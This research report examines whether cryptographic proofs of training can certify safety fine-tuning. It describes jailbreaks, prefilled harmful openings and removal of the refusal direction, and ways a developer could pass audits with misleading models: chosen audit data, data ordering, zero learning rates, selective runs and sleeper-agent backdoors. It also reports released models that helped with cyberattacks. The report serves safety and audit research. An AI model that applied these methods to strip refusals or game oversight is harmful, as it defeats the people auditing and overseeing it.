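$$0.2\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + 0.8\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

where $x'$ and $y'$ are harmless instructions and the model's own earlier answers to them, which help it stay useful. Half the time $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100.

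They continued training Llama 2's chat version with only 256 examples of this kind, alongside the harmless ones. These are the success rates of several attacks on the 330 instructions:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplying 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adding a string found by automated search | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Trying many sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

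The improvement on supplied openings is large, but the model was trained on exactly that situation, with openings of up to 100 tokens. The results on the other two attacks are better evidence that the change was general. The search-based attack still worked about half as often as before. The model's answers to ordinary instructions were only slightly worse. Training on harmful data could still undo its refusals.

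The loss covers the refusal but not the harmful opening before it. This matters to an auditor because the same examples with a loss mask that included both would also train the model to write the harmful opening. Qi and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from the formula.

### Suppressing the refusal feature during training

Xie and colleagues took the idea further with a method called DeepRefusal. Inside a language model, one direction in the space of its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) is closely linked to refusing. Researchers can estimate this direction by taking the average activations for harmful prompts and subtracting the average for harmless ones. If $\hat r$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, then

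$$h' = h - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} h$$

removes it from an activation $h$ (here an activation, not a harmful answer). A model with the direction removed usually stops refusing.

DeepRefusal trains the model to refuse while removing the refusal direction at random layers and tokens. The model therefore has to learn ways of refusing that don't depend on that direction. The training data also includes recovery examples like those of Qi and colleagues.

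Xie and colleagues used the same training set for plain refusal training, for training with recovery examples and for DeepRefusal. It contains 2,000 harmful requests, 4,000 harmless ones and 500 examples to limit needless refusals. The results for Llama 3 8B were very different:

| Training | Harmful answers, plain requests | Harmful answers, opening supplied | Harmful answers, refusal direction removed | Harmless prompts refused |
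|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 2.4% | 86.8% | 92.5% | Not reported |
| Plain refusals | 0.2% | 82.7% | 83.5% | 39.5% |
| With recovery examples | 0.6% | 3.0% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| DeepRefusal | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 28.5% |

(The last figure for DeepRefusal comes from a separate comparison, in which its attack results differ slightly.)

All three trained models refuse almost all plain harmful requests. Plain refusal training barely helped when an attacker supplied the opening of the model's answer, and it can make a model easier to attack. For Llama 2, it raised the success rate of that attack from 30% to 65%. For Llama 3, it raised the success rate of the search-based attack from 24% to 62%. A developer could complete this training in good faith, prove every step and release a model that was easier to attack than before.

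Training on recovery examples and suppressing the refusal direction during training protect against different attacks. When Xie and colleagues left out the recovery examples, DeepRefusal still withstood removal of the refusal direction, but attacks that supplied the opening of its response succeeded 84% of the time. So teaching a model to refuse without the refusal direction isn't enough to make it recover from a bad start.

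The method has drawbacks and exceptions. Raising the probability of removing the direction from 0.5 to 1 increased needless refusals from 28.5% to 49.5%. Llama 3's score for conversation quality fell from 6.9 to 5.9 out of 10. On Mistral, the disguised programming tasks still succeeded 73.5% of the time.

DeepRefusal also changes the model's calculations during training, which the list of examples doesn't show. Liao and colleagues' protocol proves ordinary LoRA training, so it would presumably need an extension to prove a DeepRefusal run.

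### Measuring depth

Zhang and colleagues used Qi and colleagues' measure to check whether FalseReject's longer, reasoned responses produce deeper changes. They compared models trained on FalseReject with the official instruction-trained versions from the same three families, measuring how far each had moved from its base model at every token of 1,000 refusals.

For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the difference from the base model stayed high after the first five tokens and was well above that of the official versions. Qwen 2.5 7B changed most at the start, but at later tokens it also remained further from its base model than the official version did.

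This supports the claim that the training data affects depth, but Zhang and colleagues measured the models partway through refusals, whereas Qi and colleagues originally measured them partway through harmful answers. A model could learn a new style of refusal, differ from its base model at every token of that refusal, and still continue a harmful answer that someone else had started. However, Zhang and colleagues report separate attack tests, including some that supplied the opening of the answer, in which their training maintained or improved the models' resistance.

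### When acting early is useful

Ma and colleagues argue that shallowness, which Qi and colleagues treat as a defect, can be useful. If the first part of an answer largely determines the rest, a developer can put the safety decision there and train the model to make it correctly.

The system makes the model write a short assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, and only then a reply. The training conversations start from requests already labelled harmful or harmless, so a simple rule can reward the model when its final decision matches the label and it also writes a reply, without another model to judge the answer. A second version uses a judge and lets the model redirect the conversation safely.

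With the rule-based reward, the average rate of safe responses over five multi-turn tests rose from 60% to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46% to 93% for Qwen3 8B. The untrained models reached 66% and 72% when asked to use the same format, so training accounted for most of Llama's gain but a little under half of Qwen's.

The written decision was essential. When Ma and colleagues removed it but kept the assessment, the training data and the judge's reward, safety fell on every test. The resulting model did worse than the original against human-written attacks. Changing the decision after the model had written it made the reply safer or less safe, depending on the change. An attacker who can control the decision could therefore influence the answer, although training made the replies more resistant to this.

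The main drawback was an increase in needless refusals, which rose from 10% to 20% for Llama and from 7% to 26% for Qwen on one set of harmless prompts. The tests replayed fixed attack scripts, so they don't show how well the system would resist an attacker who adapts to it.

The trained model's predictions differed most from those of the untrained model using the same format during the assessment and around the decision, and the two gradually converged after that. A standard that required large changes late in the answer as proof of depth could reject this model despite its strong results. Depth helps explain why some refusals fail, but an auditor can directly test whether a model recovers from a bad start.

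### What a count or a label can show

A count of safety examples is most informative when it is close to zero. If a developer claims to have taught a base model to refuse and the proof shows only ten, the auditor has good reason to doubt the claim. A large count is much weaker evidence, because the examples might be copies of each other or requests that the model already refuses, which produce almost no gradient.

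The count also depends on what qualifies as a safety example. Zhang and colleagues' 1,300 examples greatly improved the models trained on reasoning problems, but the requests in them are harmless and the responses avoid outright refusal. A rule that counted refusals of harmful requests would miss most or all of these examples.

Preference data has a similar problem. The largest dataset in *When Do Model Internals Help?* has 63,094 pairs of answers, but a filtered version, in which every prompt has one explicitly safe answer and one unsafe answer, has only 5,406. A developer could accurately report either number as the amount of safety data.

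Topic labels can show that a dataset contains nothing about weapons or self-harm, but not whether the requests vary in wording or whether the refusals include recoveries from a bad start. Bianchi and colleagues' questions would have had the same topic labels as their instructions, and the direct requests would have had the same labels as the past-tense ones.

The types of task in the training data can matter as well, and a list of harm topics wouldn't show that one was missing. *HyperSafe* (2026), which presents a method for restoring a fine-tuned model's safety while it is in use, tested the effect of leaving different types of task out of the method's training data. Leaving out instruction-following tasks raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.05% to 4.88%, while leaving out any other type kept it at 0.15% or less. Instruction-following made up six of the 18 task domains and the other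 types two or three each, so the amount of missing data may explain part of the difference.

Some checks require access to the text itself. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) removed exact and near duplicates, balanced the categories of harm, and checked by hand that no training request was a copy or trivial paraphrase of one in its safety tests. An auditor who sees only a count and a list of topics can't tell whether a developer took any of these steps. Overlap with the tests is a particular problem because a model trained on the test questions could get an excellent safety score and still comply with the same requests when they are reworded.

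## Demonstrations that a valid proof can certify a misleading model

A cryptographically valid proof can certify a high test score for a model that fails on most other data. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, built models with over 99% accuracy on an auditor's data and under 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution. The developer in their scenario trains the model with the standard algorithm on the data it committed to, so it could also produce a proof of training that the auditor would have to accept.

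In one example, an insurance company uses a model to approve or deny claims. The auditor wants accuracy above 95%, and the company wants to deny as many claims as possible. If the company knows the audit data in advance, it can choose training data that produce a model that is right about the audited claims and denies nearly all the others.

For a model $h$ and a list $S$ of $n$ claims, the error rate is

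$$\hat{\ell}_S(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y]$$

where $x$ is a claim and $y$ is the right decision. The proof establishes that this number is below a threshold $t$ for the auditor's list. But the auditor cares about the expected error on a new claim from the whole population $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\ell(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y]$$

The two numbers are usually close if the list is a large random sample that had no influence on the model. Published schemes often rely on this condition implicitly, but a sound proof doesn't guarantee that it holds.

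Luck and colleagues tested accuracy audits on six public datasets about people, covering subjects such as employment and credit. Knowing even a small part of the audit data was enough to affect the results. They also tested fairness audits on three datasets, where the gap between the shares of men and women who got a favourable decision was close to 0 on the audit data and close to 1 on other data.

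Most of this evidence concerns decision trees, simple models that sort cases through a series of threshold questions. Luck and colleagues tested no language models and call their results for neural networks preliminary. In tests with employment data, their networks averaged 88.8% accuracy on the audit data and 69.8% on other data, a much smaller gap than the largest for trees.

An auditor might try to catch the developer by comparing the training data with the audit data. Luck and colleagues tried this with Welch's t-test, which checks whether two samples have different averages. At the setting they used, the test should wrongly flag about 5% of honest datasets, but it flagged none of the misleading ones.

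### Which schemes were affected

Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published certification schemes and judged six to be at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six prove accuracy: one for decision trees, one for image classifiers (zkCNN) and one for a pipeline of older machine-learning methods (ezDPS). The papers on these three schemes leave parts of the audit unspecified, but all suggest that an auditor could use a public dataset, which a developer can download before training the model.

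Confidential-PROFITT, which certifies the fairness of decision trees, assumes that the developer commits to its real training data. P2NIA, another fairness scheme, lets the developer supply the audit data. The last of the six, Confidential-DPproof, is a proof of training for differential privacy. (Nicolas Papernot, one of the critique's authors, also co-wrote the papers on Confidential-PROFITT and Confidential-DPproof.)

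The other three schemes avoid the problem in different ways. In a protocol by Daniel Kang and colleagues, the developer commits to its model before the client reveals the test data. Both sides put down a deposit, and the developer loses its deposit if it can't prove the promised accuracy. FairProof certifies each answer separately and needs no test set, but *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) reports that a proof takes about four minutes for a network with only 130 weights.

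Franzese and colleagues' own system, OATH, lets an auditor check a sample of the answers that customers received and catch a developer who shows the auditor one model and gives customers another. OATH adds about 0.23 seconds to each customer's query, and the later check takes under ten seconds per query for a network with 42.5 million weights. They designed it for models that score cases, such as loan applications. To use OATH's approach for a chat model, an auditor would also need an agreed way to decide whether an answer was harmful.

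### Committing to the model before the test

Luck and colleagues propose a template that any of the accuracy schemes could use:

1. The developer commits to its finished model.
2. The auditor draws a fresh random sample of test cases and reveals it.
3. The developer proves how the committed model performs on that sample.

Because the developer can't change the model after step 1, the sample can't influence it.

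They also define what such an audit should guarantee. They take completeness, zero knowledge and binding (the developer can't switch models after committing) from existing definitions and add a relaxed form of soundness, which requires the audit to reject, with high probability, any model that fails a slightly weaker version of the standard. The weaker version is necessary because a finite sample can't separate a model just above the limit from one just below it.

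For accuracy, suppose the standard allows a true error rate of at most $t$. The auditor accepts a measured error of up to $t + \delta$, and a model that passes should have a true error of at most $t + 2\delta$. With $n$ test cases, the chance of rejecting a model that meets the standard is at most

$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}$$

and the same bound applies to accepting a model whose true error is above $t + 2\delta$. The cryptography adds its own tiny chance of error. With 10,000 cases and a $\delta$ of 0.02, the bound is about 0.07%.

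The same arithmetic works for refusals. If a standard allowed harmful answers to 5% of requests, an auditor with 10,000 fresh requests would accept a measured rate of up to 7% and could be confident that the true rate was no more than 9%. With the 1,254 harmful prompts in Zbib and colleagues' test, the same confidence requires a $\delta$ of about 0.056, so a model that passed could still answer 16% of harmful requests. (Tighter bounds exist for low rates, so an auditor could do somewhat better.)

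Such an audit would catch the simplest form of vacuous compliance, because a run with a learning rate of zero would fail unless the starting model already met the standard. But the guarantee covers only the kind of request that the auditor samples. If all 10,000 sampled requests were plain, a model with surface refusals could pass.

The auditor also can't reuse the sample, because the developer has now seen it. Luck and colleagues suggest collecting new data regularly, checking real user queries continuously, or using secure multiparty computation, a set of cryptographic methods that would let the two sides run the test without revealing the questions.

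### Proofs of training on data the developer chose

The template doesn't solve the problem for proofs of training, because the developer has to supply the training data. This matters even for differential privacy, where the guarantee is supposed to follow from the training procedure. The guarantee also depends on a limit on how much data each person contributes, which Confidential-DPproof doesn't check. Luck and colleagues describe how a correct, fully proved run can protect some people far less than its certificate claims. A proof of the procedure is therefore enough for differential privacy only if someone also vouches for the data.

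Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record with a personal cryptographic key, and the developer would then prove that every record has a valid signature from a different person. They leave open how to do this efficiently and whether it would stop other kinds of misleading data.

Signatures would also support the assumption in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* that the developer can't craft its own dataset. That scheme certifies how well a model generalises beyond its training data, and poor generalisation was the problem in the insurance example. For safety fine-tuning, an independent body could sign examples it had read, and the developer would prove it had trained on them. The developer then couldn't craft the data, but it could still use a tiny learning rate.

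### Harmless data in a chosen order

Even if a trusted body has approved every training example, the developer may still be able to choose their order. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) found that order alone could ruin a model's training. They considered an outsider who tampers with a developer's data pipeline, but a developer could manipulate the order in the same way.

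They tested two kinds of change on two image datasets and a set of news articles. One rearranged the batches and left their contents alone, and the other also moved examples between batches. The table shows test accuracy across four ordering rules:

| Dataset | Random order | Batches rearranged | Examples moved between batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images, 10 classes) | 91% | 78% to 80% | 26% to 31% |
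| CIFAR-100 (images, 100 classes) | 76% | 51% to 54% | 18% to 31% |
| AGNews (news articles) | 91% | 90% to 92% | 57% to 89% |

The last column overstates how well the models performed under reordering. Each figure is the best accuracy that a model reached at any point, and all of the models peaked in the first epoch, before the reordering began. In almost all later epochs, the image models did little better than guessing.

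Shumailov and colleagues also planted a hidden behaviour using only unaltered examples. An attacker with access to the model got the planted response in 91% of trials on average, compared with 99% for an attacker who altered the data.

Order matters because each batch's gradient depends on where the previous batches left the weights. Suppose a run has two batches, A and B. At the starting weights, let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be their gradients, and let $H_A$ and $H_B$ be matrices that describe how each gradient changes as the weights move. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of $\eta$, the final weights after A then B differ from those after B then A by approximately

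$$\eta^2\,(H_B\, g_A - H_A\, g_B)$$

The total movement of the weights is roughly proportional to $\eta$, but this difference is proportional to $\eta^2$. A learning rate ten times smaller therefore makes order about ten times less important relative to the total movement. Shumailov and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 and report that their attacks need a sufficiently high rate. Safety fine-tuning often uses $10^{-5}$ or less, so order probably matters less there. This is an inference, and the two rates are hard to compare because the optimisers differ.

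More recent results vary widely. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) rearranged a short stretch at the beginning of training on a set of 60,000 examples. Accuracy fell below that of normal training, but all the models kept learning, and the paper calls the effect modest. In *The Order Is The Message* (2026), two fixed orders reached 99.5% test accuracy on a task where random order reached 0.30%, with the same data and amount of computation. The paper points out that existing data audits wouldn't detect the difference, since every example is legitimate and the overall mix is unchanged.

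To prevent the developer from choosing the order of the training data, the auditor can supply the seed that determines it, after the developer has committed to the dataset. The public sampling mode in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* could do this with little change. If the developer knew the seed first, it could arrange the dataset so that the shuffle produced the order it wanted. But a random order isn't necessarily effective. In *The Order Is The Message*, random order was the one that failed, and an auditor would learn that only by testing the model.

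### Behaviour already in the starting checkpoint

A proof of safety fine-tuning doesn't cover anything that happened before the starting checkpoint. In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper from the AI company Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well except when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They then applied standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour. The hidden behaviour survived and was most persistent in the largest models. Training on the provoking prompts sometimes taught models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

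A developer who started from such a model could prove that they trained it with a strong safety recipe on excellent data, and the model could then refuse harmful requests in every ordinary test. The training might greatly improve the model's normal behaviour, so this isn't vacuous compliance in the usual sense. But the proof would be just as misleading about how the model behaves when the trigger is present.

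Later evidence suggests that further training can remove some planted behaviours. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) planted a triggered behaviour early in the fine-tuning of an 8-billion-weight Llama model, then continued with clean data. The trigger's success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

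This doesn't contradict Hubinger and colleagues, because the planted behaviours, the models and the later training were all different. But it does show that the amount of clean training can matter. Proving training on 100,000 examples at VeriLoRA's speeds would take 141 to 288 days on one A100 processor, not counting the commitments.

A known hash identifies the starting checkpoint, but it doesn't show that the model is free of hidden behaviour. The most practical check would be to require a public checkpoint trained by someone the auditor trusts. Companies that sell models they trained themselves are unlikely to accept this requirement. Without it, the auditor would need evidence about the earlier training, which is too large for current proof systems to cover.

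Checking real queries, as in OATH, helps only if the trigger is common enough. If it appears in one in 10,000 queries, a random sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including it.

### Many private attempts and one proof

Even when a rule fixes most of the recipe, random choices make some runs weaker than others. A developer can train many models in private and prove only the run it likes best. If a share $p$ of permitted runs is unusually weak, and the runs are independent, the chance that $k$ attempts include at least one of them is

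$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose 1 in 100 runs is unusually weak. A developer has a 1% chance of getting a weak run in one attempt, a 63% chance of getting at least one in 100 attempts, and a 95% chance in 300. If a small fraction $p$ of runs is weak, reaching 95% takes about $3/p$ attempts, or about 3,000 when 1 run in 1,000 is weak.

As with the team that tried twenty recipes in private, the abandoned attempts don't appear in the proof. The time needed for proving hardly discourages repeated attempts, since the developer proves only one run. On Liao and colleagues' smallest model, proving a step takes about 137 times as long as running it, so 300 unproved runs would take only a little over twice as long as proving one.

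The figure of 1 in 100 is hypothetical, and the developer's gain depends on how weak the weakest runs are. Zbib and colleagues' models varied little between seeds, so selecting by seed alone would probably gain a developer only a few percentage points. The search is much easier if the rule also lets the developer vary the learning rate or the data, because finding a weak recipe then takes no luck.

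The auditor can remove this advantage by choosing the seed after the developer has committed to the data and the rest of the recipe. The developer can still learn from private runs with other seeds which recipes tend to be weak, but it can't pick the final seed. The auditor also has to count the seeds it issues, because a developer who could request a new seed whenever it disliked the result could again choose among many attempts.

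Repeated audits have a similar problem. In the accuracy example, each audit had at most a 0.07% chance of accepting a model that was clearly too weak. Over 300 independent audits, the chance of at least one false pass could rise to about 18%. If one audit passed and the auditor published only that result, readers would not see the 299 failures.

### Claims that different data produced the same weights

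Data forging means claiming that a model was trained on one dataset when it was trained on another. (Luck and colleagues use the term differently, for training data chosen to mislead an audit.) A developer that wanted to hide its use of private records could keep the checkpoints from the real run and look for other examples that produce nearly the same update at each step. A verifier who replayed the run with the substitute data would then get nearly the same weights.

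Early papers on data forging claimed that the differences could be as small as ordinary hardware noise. This noise arises because rounding depends on the order in which a processor adds numbers. Other researchers replied that a verifier should accept no difference, and proved that the existing methods couldn't produce an exact match.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, argue that demanding an exact match is unrealistic when the verifier lacks the original hardware. To measure the noise, they retrained two small image classifiers, with about 62,000 and 5.75 million weights, on the same and different processors. They then compared this noise with the errors from published forging methods. The forging errors were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier with a sensible tolerance would detect them.

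Suliman and colleagues also examined whether a perfect forgery is possible. For fully connected networks, the substitute examples must satisfy a system of linear equations, which can have infinitely many solutions. But a solution must also be valid data, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 255. They conjecture that finding a valid solution may be computationally infeasible even for logistic regression. They haven't proved this, so a better method could still appear.

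Their reassurance may not extend to a run with very small updates. If the developer replaces a batch $B$ with another batch $B'$, the error after one step of plain gradient descent is

$$\eta\,\|g(B) - g(B')\|$$

where $g$ is the gradient for each batch. Suliman and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01. At a rate of $10^{-9}$, the same two gradients would produce an error ten million times smaller, which could easily fall below a fixed tolerance. At a rate of zero, the error is exactly zero for every possible substitute. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it follows directly from the formula.

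Proof systems that use exact whole-number arithmetic have no hardware noise, so they can require a match with no tolerance. This rules out approximate forgeries but not training with a learning rate of zero. The proof therefore gives the auditor useful evidence about the data only if the updates are much larger than the tolerance. Otherwise, a developer could commit to a respected safety dataset, prove that it had trained on every example, and release a model that had learned nothing from them.

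## Existing rules and released models: procedure requirements compared with results

China's rules for AI chatbots set numerical targets for a finished model's refusals, but hardly any for the training that should produce those refusals. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, set the targets in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Companies assess their services against this document when they file them with the authorities.

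The refusal test uses two banks of at least 500 questions each. One holds questions the model should refuse and covers 17 risks, such as inciting subversion of the state, promoting terrorism and various kinds of discrimination. The other holds questions the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, ethnicity, gender and health. The assessor draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second.

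In another test, the assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of all 31 listed risks. Only the model's raw output counts, so a company can't pass by filtering the answers.

The same document is the basis for a national standard, State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The standard keeps these figures but moves the refusal rates and the sizes of the banks into an appendix labelled "for Reference". The main text keeps the 90% requirement. Its only rule on refusals is that the model must decline obviously extreme questions and questions obviously meant to produce illegal content, and answer all others.

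The standard has limited legal force. *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025), a listing by a company that sells translated standards, classifies it as "Recommended". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translates many of these documents, and its *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) says it is unclear how far Chinese companies will follow them in their rush to release new models.

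### What the Chinese rules require of training

Most of the numerical requirements for training concern bad data. A company must check a sample from each source before and after collecting the data, and can't use the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", a category that covers 29 of the 31 risks. A manual check of at least 4,000 items from the whole training set must find at least 96% acceptable, and an automated check of at least a tenth of the set must find at least 98% acceptable.

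All of these are limits on harmful material, much like the quotas in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*. A company could meet them without training on any refusals. Read literally, the 5% limit might exclude some good safety data. A public dataset of preference pairs, with one safe and one unsafe answer to each request, contains far more than 5% harmful text. The standard has separate rules for labelling safety data, so an assessor may well treat such a dataset differently, but the limit has no exception for it.

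The 2025 standard mentions safety fine-tuning only as an example of what a company may do during training. Once the service is running, the company must correct the safety problems that its monitoring finds, using targeted fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other methods. The standard does not set a minimum number of examples or steps for either stage, or mention the learning rate. It does require companies to treat the safety of the model's answers as one of the main measures of quality during training.

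To check the safety measures used during training, the assessor reads the company's technical plans and training records. The records should describe the safety work and include test results, but this clause sets no minimum score. A run with a learning rate of zero could apparently satisfy it, since the run would leave complete records. A proof of training would show that the records were true, but it would not make the clause harder to meet.

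The rule on labelling is stricter. At least one reviewer other than the labeller must approve each safety example. An auditor therefore knows that a second person has read the text, which a topic label in a cryptographic proof doesn't show. However, a company could comply with only ten approved examples.

CSET translated a draft of a companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*. China issued the final version in April 2025, but CSET had found no public copy of the full text when it published the translation. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether it set a minimum amount of safety data.

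The rules also cover the starting checkpoint. TC260 requires a company that builds on someone else's model to choose one already filed with the authorities. The 2025 standard calls for companies to inspect their models regularly for backdoors, the kind of hidden behaviour that survived safety training in *Sleeper Agents*. The assessor looks for a detection plan and inspection records, but the standard doesn't specify how good the detection method has to be.

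The table applies these clauses to a run that leaves the model unchanged. The answers in the last column are inferences from the text.

| Requirement | What the assessor examines | Could the unchanged model pass? |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 5% bad content in any data source | Data samples and company records | Yes |
| A reviewer approves each safety example | Labelling records | Yes |
| Safety measures during training | Technical plans and training records | Apparently yes |
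| At least 90% acceptable answers | At least 1,000 answers | Only if the starting model already could |
| Refusal rates of at least 95% and at most 5% | At least 300 questions from each bank | Only if the starting model already could |

TC260 also lets a company replace a measure in the document with another that achieves the same safety effect. The company has to mark the clause as "does not conform", explain the difference and supply proof that its alternative works. So evidence about results can partly make up for a missing procedure. The document has no provision that lets a company excuse a poor refusal score by showing that it trained the model carefully.

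### What could still pass the refusal test

The two refusal-rate limits catch different failures. Zbib and colleagues' Llama model would have failed both limits before its refusal-only training. After ten steps of that training, it refused everything, so it would have passed the first limit and failed the second. Their models trained for 50 steps on mostly harmless examples would also have failed the second. Zbib and colleagues did not use the questions in the Chinese banks, so these comparisons are only illustrations.

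Surface refusals are harder to catch. The questions cover many topics across the 17 risks, but the test doesn't require rewordings, multi-turn conversations or answers prefilled with a harmful opening. If a company writes its questions plainly, a model that has learned little more than to open with a stock refusal phrase could refuse 95% of them.

One optional measure in the 2025 standard is a bank of harder questions that can cause the particular model to produce risky answers, which would naturally include successful jailbreaks. The company uses this bank to improve the model and then tests the model again. No pass rate applies, and the clause doesn't require new questions for the second test. A company that reused the old ones would partly be measuring how well the model had memorised them.

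The main refusal test has a similar weakness. Under TC260's rules, a company can assess itself or hire someone else. A company that assesses itself writes the questions, draws the sample, and knows the questions before it finishes the model. Three people in positions of responsibility must sign the report, and the company must update its bank of questions that the model should refuse, though monthly updates are only recommended. These requirements discourage outright lying and keep the questions from getting too old, but they are much weaker than Luck and colleagues' template, in which the developer commits to the model before an auditor reveals a fresh sample.

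Sampling error is a smaller problem unless the company can repeat the test. Suppose the bank is large and the model would answer 7.6% of the questions it should refuse. In a random sample of 300, it would answer 15 or fewer, and so pass, about 1 time in 20. The document doesn't limit the number of samples a company may draw. With 20 independent samples, the model would have about a 64% chance of passing at least once.

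The choice of topics matters more for the most dangerous requests. TC260 tells companies to pay attention to the risk that AI could write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons. But none of the 17 risks in the refusal bank mentions malware or weapons, so a company could build a complete bank without a question about either. Passing the test would then be little evidence of whether the model helps with them.

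### Europe and California

The main European and Californian rules also leave the training method to the developer. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Its examples of safety measures include filtering the training data and fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests. Under the code, the measures a developer chooses must be robust to attacks such as jailbreaks. This requirement concerns results, and surface refusals should fail it if the tests are good enough.

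California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. As adopted, the law did not prescribe a learning rate, a number of training steps or a minimum amount of safety data, and it did not require a proof of training.

### Tests of released models

Government evaluations show how models behave after all their training, including parts no outsider has seen. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested several Chinese models. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic.

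Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. NIST's announcement presents the results as evidence of American dominance, so independent replication would be valuable, but small choices in the test are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Measuring how much the jailbreak contributed to the 94% would require knowing how often the model answers the same requests without it.

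*Security Stress Test*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that a later model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, blocked every direct harmful request in the test, which covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and other terrorism-related activities. Attacks on the model succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. An auditor who made only direct requests would have given it a perfect score.

This is the same pattern as in the laboratory experiments, in a model that many people use. Not every model shows it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, mostly refused malicious requests about cyberattacks, with or without a jailbreak.

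CAISI wrote 30 such requests, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. It first submitted them without a jailbreak, then tried 30 public jailbreaks and used the one that worked best on each model. It also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained, because a jailbroken model may agree to help and then write something useless. For GLM-5.2, the best jailbreak tended to reduce the detail.

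The test used only 30 requests, and a model that would comply with 9.5% of such requests would still have a 5% chance of refusing them all. CAISI also used only public jailbreaks here, so the results don't show how well GLM-5.2 would resist an attack designed for it.

GLM-5.2 behaved very differently as an agent, using software tools to work through tasks by itself. CAISI gave it ten tasks that required turning a known software flaw into a working attack, with up to 300 turns for each. GLM-5.2 never refused. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with cyberattacks when the request isn't openly malicious.

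This result could reflect a gap in the training, perhaps because the safety data contained chat requests and no agent tasks. Or Z.ai may have wanted the model to help, since security researchers also do this kind of work to test software.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), co-written by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), had a similar finding. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, attempted exploit development and attacks on a simulated company network, and its safeguards didn't stop it. In one of ten attempts, it completed all 32 steps of the network attack. The network had no active defenders, but the result shows that the model can sometimes carry out the tasks it fails to refuse.

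### Why these results don't reveal the training

The evaluations are poor evidence of how much safety training a developer did, partly because CAISI didn't test the same kind of system in every case. In the GLM-5.2 report, it ran the safeguard tests on American models with their system-level protections on, including separate classifiers where the developer used them. It tested the Chinese models without adding such protections, because people who host these models themselves would often run them that way. If a request to an American model was blocked, the reason might be a classifier rather than the model's own training.

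That setup suits CAISI's purpose of comparing what people can get from each model. It also means that GLM-5.2's answers reflect the model's own behaviour. CAISI used the reduced-precision version of the weights that Z.ai appears to serve to its users, and checked that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published scores. Those scores were for science and mathematics, so they don't show whether the lower precision affected refusals.

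Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals, for example by suppressing the refusal direction that Xie and colleagues studied. CAISI did not test models altered this way, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models it tested. A released model could have had extensive safety training and still offer little protection against a user willing to modify it.

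Even when a model's own refusals are clearly weak, outsiders usually can't tell why, because developers rarely publish their full training methods. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models notes gaps in what DeepSeek disclosed about where its training data came from. An outsider who can't tell how a company collected its data has little hope of reconstructing its safety fine-tuning from the finished model.

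Several training histories could produce a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which refuses every plain request but fails under almost every attack. The developer might have trained it briefly on plain refusals, or for a long time on data without jailbreaks. Jain and colleagues' toy models showed much the same pattern after 10,000 steps of safety fine-tuning.

When properly trained models fail a jailbreak test about as often as models with only token safety training, failing the test is weak evidence of token training. In an invented example, 10% of released models had only token training, and 95% of those fail the test, as do 80% of the properly trained models. A model that fails then has about a 12% chance of having had only token training, compared with 10% before the test.

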